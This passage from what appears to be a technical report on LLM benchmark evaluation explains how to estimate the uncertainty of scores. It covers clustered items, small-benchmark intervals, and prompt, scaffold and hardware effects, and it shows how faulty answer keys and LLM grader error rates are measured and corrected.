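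Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. With one run per item, the standard uncertainty of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score, $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$.

If the measurand is the difference between two models' accuracy on these particular benchmark items, pairing the results by item does not reduce the uncertainty. The choice of items adds no error, and the random variation between one model's runs is independent of the other's.

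Comparing two models on the same items does not always show which is better when their scores are close. Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models and compared each with the next one in the ranking, using paired items and five runs. In 12 of the 15 comparisons, the difference was not statistically significant at the 95% level.

### Items that come in groups

So far every formula has assumed independent items, but many benchmarks contain groups of related ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions wrong, so the questions carry less information than their number suggests. Miller adds the missing covariances:

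$$u_{\text{clustered}}^2 = u^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i<j} d_{ic}\,d_{jc}$$

where $d_{ic}$ is the mark for item $i$ in group $c$ minus the mean score, and the inner sum runs over every pair of items in the group. For one Anthropic model on DROP, this raised the standard uncertainty from 0.44 to 1.34, a factor of three. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each, the factor was 1.9.

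A developer can estimate this added variance in advance with the design effect, a formula from survey sampling. If each group has $m$ items and the correlation between items of the same group is $\rho_g$, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho_g$. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the formula on GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics questions into templates and varies the names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Intervals that treated the problems as independent were equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 51% of the time.

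The plain formula predicted an increase by a factor of 2.8, but the actual factor was 3.5. Qiu traced the gap to the limited supply of templates. Drawing 100 templates used up a large share of those available, which made the baseline scores unusually stable. A formula that allowed for this came within a few percent of the actual factor.

SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu found that the repository explained only about 3.4% of the variance in outcomes for a typical system. Even so, if the repositories were equally large (about 42 tasks each), the design effect would be 2.4. For a system that solves 70% of the tasks, the standard uncertainty when generalizing to other similar repositories would then be about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 2.0 from the simple formula. The repositories differ greatly in size, which makes the design effect larger.

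Corrections computed from a benchmark's own data fail when the benchmark has very few groups. For samples of 40 tasks from two repositories, Qiu resampled whole repositories to get a 95% interval, which contained the true value only 53% of the time. With a single repository, the data held no information about differences between repositories, and coverage was zero. Qiu restored coverage to about 95% by taking the correlation from earlier systems' published results and widening the interval accordingly. The technician in the weighing example similarly used earlier repeated weighings to judge a single reading.

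### Small benchmarks

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard uncertainties, assumes that the mean score is roughly normally distributed. That assumption is safe with thousands of items. But harder and more specialised benchmarks tend to be small, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the interval is then too narrow. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.)

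The failure is clearest at extreme scores. If a model gets all 20 questions of a benchmark right, the estimated standard uncertainty is $\sqrt{1 \times 0/20} = 0$, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. To test less extreme cases, Bowyer and colleagues simulated tens of thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracies. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often on smaller benchmarks. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed marks, had the same problem.

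Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for independent items with one run each. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy $p$ that is compatible with the observed score, judging each candidate by its own variance $p(1-p)/n$ instead of the variance at the observed score:

$$\frac{\bar s + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\bar s(1-\bar s)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

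A Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all accuracies are equally likely and updates it on $S$ correct answers out of $n$, which gives a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+n-S$. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% and the Bayesian one from 84% to 99.9%. The differences between interval methods shrink quickly as benchmarks grow. For a score of 80% on 198 items, the normal interval runs from 74.4% to 85.6% and the Wilson interval from 73.9% to 85.0%.

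With grouped items or paired models there is no equally simple formula. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of these cases, only Bayesian methods that modelled the groups or the pairing had the right coverage at small sample sizes. The test somewhat favoured these methods, because they assumed the same kind of distribution that was used to generate the data. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than intervals based on the normal approximation.

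### The mixed models in NIST's study

The methods above estimate a model's accuracy from its own marks. Keller and colleagues also fitted generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other fields that can analyse many AI models and items together. In its simplest form such a model resembles the equation from item response theory:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_j - b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

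where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that AI model $j$, with ability $\theta_j$, gets item $i$ right. The difficulties $b_i$ count as draws from a population with standard deviation $\tau$, which the analyst estimates along with the abilities. Generalized accuracy is then the average of $p_{ij}$ over that whole population. This requires more assumptions than averaging marks does. The simplest form requires difficulties that follow a bell curve and AI models that all find the same items hard, though more elaborate versions can relax the second requirement.

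Keller and colleagues applied the method to all their AI models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave about the same generalized accuracies as simpler methods. The simple average had the widest intervals, averaging over several runs per item narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. This further narrowing depends on the mixed model's additional assumptions. NIST claims it only when the statistical model is well specified, and adds that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data.

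The fitted model also splits the variance into between-item and within-item parts. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard: Penguins in a Table, which has word problems about small tables, and Formal Fallacies, which asks whether an argument is valid. On the penguin questions, the AI models were more consistent from run to run on any one question, but their performance varied more between questions. An AI model that scores 83% on both tasks has the same total variance on each, 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.14. Repeated runs reduce only the within-item part, so they would improve the estimate of its generalized accuracy more on Formal Fallacies than on the penguin questions.

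The difficulty estimates for GPQA-Diamond showed that the chemistry questions were particularly hard for these AI models. A new set of questions "of the same kind" would therefore be harder or easier depending on how many were about chemistry.

### If the items are not a random sample

That dependence points to a weakness in generalized accuracy, whose formulas treat the items as random draws from a population. Few developers draw items that way, as the review by Bean and colleagues showed. Miller calls the population hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Zhou and colleagues used the 100 newest public problems on LeetCode, except one with missing data. They acknowledge that this set includes nearly all the problems from one period, so treating it as a sample from a wider population is an idealisation.

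One answer is to define the population by how the developers collected the items. Indeed treats the MMLU-Pro questions on a topic as a sample of similarly challenging problems "filtered the same way", and reads the interval as the sensitivity of the score to the specific items included. This reading is reasonable, but it covers only the other items that the same process might have produced, and leaves out any difference between those items and the tasks a user cares about. For example, more AIME questions would narrow the interval for AIME-like questions without showing how the model handles larger numbers.

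A larger sample does not remove such a difference. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which responses that a participant had rejected were about twice as likely to be sampled as the others. As the samples grew, the bias remained, the intervals narrowed around the wrong value, and their coverage fell well below 95%. Qiu's experiment on SWE-bench shows how easily a selection rule can cause such a bias. Giving each eligible repository the same chance of selection, regardless of its size, put the average score 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks.

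An evaluator making a claim about a wider population needs a separate line in the uncertainty budget for how the items were selected. The evaluator will usually estimate this uncertainty by a Type B evaluation, for example from the spread of scores across benchmarks that different teams built for the same purpose.

The alternative is to report benchmark accuracy, which requires no wider population of questions. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, considers this the right target when reporting performance on a fixed, published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, since a repeat of the evaluation would use the same items. Wang thinks it is rarely enough, because people usually care about the ability behind the score. He makes exceptions where the items themselves matter, such as a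 driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems.

An evaluator can also report both figures. For the 198-item example with one run, the score would be 80%, with a standard uncertainty of 1.4 points for these items and 2.8 points for items the same developers might have written instead.

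## How far do prompts, scaffolds and serving systems move a score?

The same model can score differently on the same items when an evaluator rewords the prompt, changes the scaffold or runs the model on other hardware. How much uncertainty this adds depends first on how the evaluator defines the measurand. If the definition fixes a factor, for example by naming one prompt, that factor adds no uncertainty as long as the evaluator holds it constant. The evaluator can instead treat the setting as a draw from a range of acceptable settings and include the spread of scores over that range in the uncertainty budget.

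### One prompt change, treated both ways

Suppose an evaluator runs the 198-item benchmark from the previous section ten times with the instruction "Answer with the letter of the correct option" and averages 80%, then runs it ten more times with "Reply with one letter only" and averages 77%. Random variation between runs contributes only about half a point of standard uncertainty to each average, so the wording probably caused most of the difference.

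Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark with one prompt wording and 77% with another. If the measurand is defined as accuracy with the first wording, the result is 80% with a standard uncertainty of 0.45 points, and the prompt adds nothing to the uncertainty budget. The 77% is then a correct result for a different measurand. If the definition allows any reasonable wording, the two scores are samples from a range of possible scores. Their standard deviation is $3/\sqrt{2} = 2.1$ points, which is the uncertainty that the choice of wording adds to a score obtained with only one. Averaging the two gives 78.5%, with 1.5 points of uncertainty from the wording. Two scores are too few to estimate the standard deviation reliably, so the evaluator should try several more wordings.

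With $V$ settings, $n$ items and $R$ runs of each item under each setting, the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy becomes

$$u^2 = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{if}^2}{nV} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nVR}$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance from settings that shift the whole score, $\sigma_{if}^2$ the variance from settings that make some items easier and others harder, and $\sigma_w^2$ the within-item variance. More items reduce the last two terms but not the first.

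*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a fuller version of this formula and demonstrates it on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. Three model graders scored 4,676 of these comparisons with five prompts. Intervals based on one grader and one prompt had reasonable coverage at 100 comparisons. At 2,000, they contained the average over all graders and prompts only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one grader and prompt.

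Someone also has to decide which settings are acceptable. Messing requires all versions of a prompt to keep the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. In a test on the knowledge benchmark MMLU, one of five prompt wordings did not ask the model to answer with a letter, and the evaluation software cut off many of the resulting answers. Messing excluded that wording. Counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have made prompts the largest source of variance.

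### Prompt format

Sclar and colleagues reported in 2024 that formatting choices alone could change one model's accuracy by as much as 76 points. Messing cites this figure to show how much a developer might gain by picking a favourable format. It is a maximum, and more recent measurements are mostly far smaller. If accuracy were equally likely to fall anywhere in a 76-point range, the standard uncertainty would be 22 points, too large for almost any comparison between models.

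Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the prompts of eight benchmarks without changing what they asked. A model judge and, for the riskiest changes, three human annotators checked samples, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the information needed to answer. For six multiple-choice benchmarks, the average drops in percentage points from the original prompt to the most damaging change of each kind were:

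| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding means quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases. Each figure is for the worst change in its group, so it overstates the effect of a typical change.

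Whether the first column belongs in an uncertainty budget depends on the measurand. Benchmark questions normally contain few typos, so an evaluator who only wants to cover reasonable formats can leave it out. The remaining effects for Claude Opus 4.5 are all below 2 points. Typos consistently lower the score, so if the measurand is accuracy for people who type carelessly, the evaluator should measure accuracy on prompts with typos instead of widening the interval around the clean score.

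Romanou and colleagues also estimate that altered prompts account for about half of the variance in most open models' marks and more than a quarter in commercial models' marks. These are upper bounds, because a single run per prompt cannot separate the prompt's effect from chance. They also describe the variance of marks on single items, much of which averages out over a whole benchmark. For a model at 80%, a quarter of the variance is 0.04, which would move a 198-item score by only about 1.4 points if the changes were independent from item to item.

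Giving every model the same prompt does not guarantee a fair comparison, since a prompt can suit one model better than another. Romanou and colleagues tested six open models and found that a single change to the prompt altered their ranking in 63% of cases. Changes to quotation marks and line breaks affected the order most. The percentage overstates the disruption, though, because it includes swaps between nearly equal models.

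A Type A evaluation is practical for most question-and-answer benchmarks. An evaluator who already plans five runs per item can use a different wording for each without adding runs. The scatter of the five scores then reflects both wording and random variation between runs, so the uncertainty budget should not include a separate line for random variation. For long agent tasks, a Type B range may have to suffice, based on a few wordings on a subset of tasks or on published results for the same benchmark and a similar model. The range should cover only scores from wordings that the evaluator would be willing to use for the reported score.

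### Scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is a preregistered comparison of six models on four safety benchmarks, with 60,112 scored responses. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy may then revise it. Map-reduce splits the question into parts, sends them to separate model calls ("workers") and combines the results.

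When results were pooled over models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for multi-agent and 68.6% for map-reduce scaffolds. The effect of a scaffold could differ greatly between models. On questions that test sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

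Map-reduce also changed the task, because most workers never saw the answer options and were in effect answering open-ended questions, although the final step did have the options. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same items with and without options. Without them, the sycophancy-resistance score was 19.6 points higher and MMLU accuracy was 9.2 points lower. Different graders marked the two formats, so these differences cannot be attributed to the missing options alone.

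Gringras divided the variance of the individual marks among the factors:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 77.6% |

Averaging over hundreds of items shrinks most of "everything else", which is mainly differences between items and luck, but it does not shrink the scaffold's 0.5%. The variance of a mark is about 0.19 here, so 0.5% of it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points between the pooled scores. For one model on one benchmark, the interactions with the scaffold also count, including a three-way interaction of about 0.8% within "everything else". Together these shares come to 3.3%, or a standard deviation of about 8 points.

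Most of this difference comes from map-reduce. If the evaluator excludes it for changing the question, as Messing excluded the faulty prompt, the pooled scores of the other three procedures differ by less than a point, though individual models' scores still moved by up to 3.9 points.

Gringras also asked how far a model's average safety score would hold up with other scaffolds and benchmarks. The generalizability coefficient answers this with a ratio of variances:

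$$G = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance between models' average scores over all scaffolds and benchmarks of the kind tested, and $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the variance of the errors from using only these four scaffolds and four benchmarks. A coefficient of 1 means the observed differences between models would persist with new scaffolds and benchmarks, and 0 means they are entirely due to the particular ones chosen.

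The estimate was 0.25, so only a quarter of the variance in average scores reflected lasting differences between models. In points, lasting differences had a standard deviation of about 2.6, compared with 4.5 for the errors. But the 95% interval for the coefficient ran from 0 to 0.88, which spans "useless" to "very good", because the calculation had only five models to work with. (Gringras left out Gemini 3 Pro, which had no valid sycophancy data.)

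The low estimate also reflects the benchmarks more than the scaffolds. Gringras projects that using twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the coefficient to 0.51. That implies the error variance would fall to a third, which matches tripling the number of benchmarks rather than doubling the number of scaffolds.

For agent tasks, Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models with six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If two models run with the same scaffold, this interaction contributes $3.5\sqrt{2} = 4.9$ points of uncertainty to a claim that one model is better across scaffolds. Even with no other source of uncertainty, that model would need a lead of nearly 10 points for the 95% interval to exclude zero. The published intervals, which account only for variation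 between reruns of the same tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. With scaffold variance included, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

The research organisation Epoch AI avoids this by reporting Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and agent software, which makes the scaffold a fixed part of the measurand. An evaluator who wants to make a broader claim can do a Type A evaluation on short questions, where each extra scaffold adds only a few calls per item. Few evaluators can run the thousands of extra attempts needed on agent tasks. They can instead take a Type B value from a study of the same benchmark, such as Messing's 3.5 points, or run two or three scaffolds that people actually use on a subset of tasks. The largest published gap is a poor basis for the range unless the intended users' scaffolds differ as much as the two scaffolds in that comparison.

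### Rounding and batching at temperature zero

Identical prompts often produce different answers even at temperature zero, where the answers should be the same. The hardware adds up long lists of numbers with limited precision, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. That order depends on the type and number of chips and on the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. When two candidate words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

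Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of a small DeepSeek reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.2 points on 30 AIME problems and 1.0 on the 500 MATH500 problems. In the more precise 32-bit format FP32, the standard deviations were 0 and 0.1.

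Benchmark size explains part of the difference, as one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. But size alone would make the AIME figure about four times the MATH500 figure, and it was almost nine times as large. Harder problems probably need longer reasoning, which gives rounding differences more chances to change the answer.

An evaluator who runs an open model can control this factor by using FP32, which according to Yuan and colleagues doubles memory use and running time. The evaluator can also do a Type A evaluation by repeating the benchmark with a few batch sizes and chip counts. At higher temperatures, rounding rarely needs its own line in the uncertainty budget. With 64 runs per AIME problem, the DeepSeek model's average accuracy varied between setups by 0.4 points in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32. Chance probably caused much of the variation in both cases, and the line for repeated runs already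 covers it.

### Memory and time limits

Scores on agent tasks also depend on the computer the agent works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system stopped any task as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief peaks above that limit.

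Anthropic then ran the same model and scaffold with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The success rate rose by 6 points in total. Up to three times the recommended amounts, system failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate stayed within the noise because most of the attempts that no longer hit a system failure would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while system failures fell by only 1.6 points, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by 1.5 points.

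Most outside evaluators cannot repeat a whole agent benchmark six times, so they will usually need a Type B estimate. Anthropic reports a spread of just under 2 points across moderate resource settings, which gives a standard uncertainty of about 0.6 points if treated as a uniform distribution. For a published score with no information about resources, the full 6-point spread would give 1.7 points. Anthropic also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day but did not measure the size of the change, so anyone who includes that effect must rely on judgement or on their own runs at different times.

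The better option is to set the limits where moderate changes do not meaningfully affect scores. Anthropic recommends specifying a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher cut-off for each task, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used this method to set its time, processor and memory limits, and had fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

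But noise can hide a real difference, especially with few runs. Gringras used a stricter criterion for scaffolds, an equivalence test. The whole 90% interval for the difference must lie within a margin set in advance. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold passed with a margin of 2 points. An evaluator could use the same test to justify a band of resource limits.

### Models behind shared endpoints

Many evaluators can reach a model only through a company's shared endpoint, which also handles other customers' requests. They can fix the model name and the temperature but not the hardware or the batching. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, show how incomplete this control can be. They wanted to use language models to judge partial solutions to arithmetic problems, and preregistered the reliability the models had to reach before being used this way.

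The observers twice fell short of the required consistency. When the first one judged the same solutions again in the same session, its new rankings had a correlation of 0.40 with its earlier ones, against a required 0.90. In the second campaign, Zhu and Zhang sent identical requests a day apart, and agreement was 0.78 against a required 0.99. Their records showed no fault, since every request had arrived intact and the service reported the same settings each time.

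In follow-up tests, agreement was about 0.80 whether the repeat came on the same day or a later one, so gradual change in the service was not the main problem on the days sampled. Four providers had median agreements between 0.74 and 0.88. Running the model on a self-hosted server, with software designed to give the same result for any batch size, helped only under light load. Under heavy load, disagreement rose 8.4-fold.

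The task behind these figures was close to a worst case, because the observers had to rank solutions with almost identical scores, and a tiny disturbance could change the order. Right-or-wrong marks are less sensitive to small disturbances than rankings, and random errors in them partly cancel in the average, so these figures do not mean that a benchmark score on a shared endpoint is off by 20%. The main analyses also rest on 31 groups of tasks and 100 repeated requests, although the study made 52,988 request attempts in total.

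A Type A evaluation is practical here for short questions. The evaluator repeats some of the items at several times of day and on several days, then estimates the uncertainty from the scatter of the scores. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot using about 2% of their calls would have revealed both failures. But repetition cannot show what the same model would score on another provider's hardware. A claim that covers other providers needs runs on some of them, or a Type B range from published comparisons.

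### Effects on older and newer models

Type B ranges often come from tests of models that companies have since replaced, and some of the effects differ a good deal in newer models. Padding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 1.9. Typos lowered their scores by 9.4 and 6.5 points, respectively. Romanou and colleagues conclude that the leading models are sensitive to prompts in much the same way as smaller open ones, but their data support this better for typos than for padding. These data cannot establish whether size or newer training methods reduced the effect of padding, because the models differ in both.

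The way people use models has changed too. Romanou and colleagues asked for the answer letter in their multiple-choice tests and ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, whereas models that reason at length might recover from a badly formatted question. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop from three damaging changes, including typos, only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that agents built on 14 leading models often coped with technical faults but could still fail when someone reworded an instruction. It gives no effect sizes for an uncertainty budget.

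Longer reasoning can increase the effect of rounding. In BF16 on AIME, the scores of the two reasoning models Yuan and colleagues tested had standard deviations of 4.6 and 9.2 points, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the two other models. All four were small models with room to gain or lose points. A current model that solves nearly every problem may word its answers differently across setups and still get the same score.

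Changing the scaffold moves some models' scores much more than others', even among models tested at the same time. Gringras found that the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold averaged 27.7 points for DeepSeek V3.2 but 6.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. The effect persists in newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, whose ARC-AGI-3 scores differed by more than 35 points between scaffolds.

Before using a published range, an evaluator can run the current model on a subset of items under the two settings whose scores differed most in the earlier study. A much smaller gap would justify a narrower range, provided the subset is large enough to detect a gap as large as the original.

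## How are errors in grading and answer keys measured and corrected?

An evaluator who varies the prompt, scaffold and hardware can still report a wrong score, because all the runs share the same marking. If an answer key is wrong or a software test rejects valid code, every model that gives a right answer loses the mark every time. The evaluator can correct this by finding the faulty item and repairing or dropping it. A human grader or LLM judge gets only some marks wrong. Finding all those mistakes would require re-marking everything, but an evaluator can estimate the error rate, correct the score and include the correction's uncertainty in the uncertainty budget.

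### Wrong keys and faulty tests

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, and software marks each submitted answer right or wrong. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Because the review covered the whole benchmark, the 42% is not extrapolated from a sample.

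Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by a digital agency, reports that the corrected set raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly intact. Wrong keys should have roughly this effect, since they penalise any model that solves the problem. Models don't all lose the same number of points, though, because a model that cannot solve a problem loses nothing when the key is wrong.

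OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 software tasks, those that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the task description, so working solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked features missing from the description.

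The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI picked because faults were most likely there. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, but the true share is probably higher because the audit skipped the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Skipping them also made the audit less likely to catch tests that accept bad code, which turn up mostly among the tasks a model passes, than tests that reject good code, which turn up among the tasks it fails.

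An evaluator needs the marks for each task, not just the published total, to drop the 82 faulty tasks and rescore. Suppose a model scores 80.9%, the best result at the time of the audit. If it passed none of the faulty tasks, it solved 97% of the other 418. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning drew on knowledge of the software's later release notes. If the model that scored 80.9% also passed 31 faulty tasks, it solved only 89% of the others. The size of the correction therefore depends on what was in each model's training data.

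OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement, and traces the faults to the benchmark's origin in real software projects, which left tasks too strict, too vague or misleading. A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes a separate audit of the full set in which 15% to 24% of tasks were judged unsolvable. The two audits may have counted different things, since a broken task can still be solvable. With no better information, an evaluator could treat every share from 15% to 30% as equally likely. This Type B evaluation gives an estimate of 22.5% with a standard uncertainty of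 4.3 percentage points.

A random sample would give a better estimate with modest effort, as long as it includes items that models pass. If experts check 100 randomly chosen items and find 16 faulty, the estimated share of faulty items is 16%, with a standard uncertainty of 3.7 percentage points.

### Correcting for a grader's error rates

A grader that marks answers right or wrong can make two mistakes. Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If the model's true accuracy is $\theta$, the grader's pass rate is

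$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

The first term counts right answers that pass and the second counts wrong answers that pass. Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives $p = \theta(q_1 + q_0 - 1) + 1 - q_0$, and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines how well the correction works for LLM graders.

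Suppose an LLM grader passes 20% of a model's answers to 500 items. Experts have labelled 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the grader marked 90 of each group correctly, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. The corrected accuracy is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 12.5%.

The correction is large because most of the answers are wrong, so a grader that passes only 10% of wrong answers still passes many of them. Among 2,000 answers at 12.5% accuracy, 250 are right and 1,750 are wrong. The grader passes 225 of the right answers and 175 of the wrong ones. The resulting pass rate is 20% (400 of 2,000), and nearly half of the passed answers are wrong.

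The uncertainty follows from the GUM's rule for combining inputs. Each standard uncertainty comes from the usual formula for a proportion, and the multiplier is the GUM's sensitivity coefficient, which is unrelated to the grader's sensitivity:

| Input | Standard uncertainty | Multiplier | Contribution | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, 20% of 500 items | 1.8 points | 1.25 | 2.2 points | 31% |
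| Specificity, 0.90 from 100 wrong answers | 3.0 points | 1.09 | 3.3 points | 67% |
| Sensitivity, 0.90 from 100 right answers | 3.0 points | −0.16 | 0.5 points | 1% |
| **Combined** | | | **4.0 points** | |

Specificity contributes most to the combined uncertainty because most of the answers are wrong, which gives the grader many chances to pass a wrong one. For a model that gets most items right, sensitivity would contribute most. The evaluator can use the table to decide which data to collect next. Quadrupling the number of items to 2,000 would lower the combined uncertainty to 3.5 points, while quadrupling the labelled wrong answers to 400 would lower it to 2.8.

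Without the correction, the evaluator would report 20% with a 95% interval from 16.5% to 23.5%, which excludes the corrected value.

However, the correction uses 200 expert labels inefficiently when only one model is being evaluated. If experts marked a random 200 of the model's own 500 answers, they could estimate its accuracy without an LLM grader, with a standard uncertainty of $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875/200}$ = 2.3 points. The correction saves labour only if the evaluator reuses the same error rates for many models, which assumes that the grader is equally accurate on all of them.

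### Graders that treat models differently

Suppose the grader's specificity differs slightly between models. A second model also has a true accuracy of 12.5%, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, so the grader's specificity on them is 0.85 and it passes 24.4% of the model's answers. An evaluator who reuses the first model's specificity of 0.90 gets a corrected accuracy of 18.0%, and the second model appears to lead by 5.5 points. Testing more items would not remove this error, but would make the evaluator more confident in the lead.

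The correction divides by $J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$, called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. Any mismatch in the error rates therefore grows by a factor of 1.25 when $J$ is 0.8 and by a factor of 5 when $J$ is 0.2.

Fiedler tested the correction on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, where the answer key supplied the truth. Two LLM graders marked answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

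| Method | Biology (true lead 4.8) | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected marks | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from Qwen's answers only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| PPI++ | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

In biology, Gemma was better, but the uncorrected marks put Qwen well ahead, and correcting both models with the same error rates more than doubled the error. Mistral Large, the grader, had marked 98.8% of Qwen's right answers as correct but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the correction divides by $J$, which was only 0.09 for Gemma, so the interval was too wide to use.

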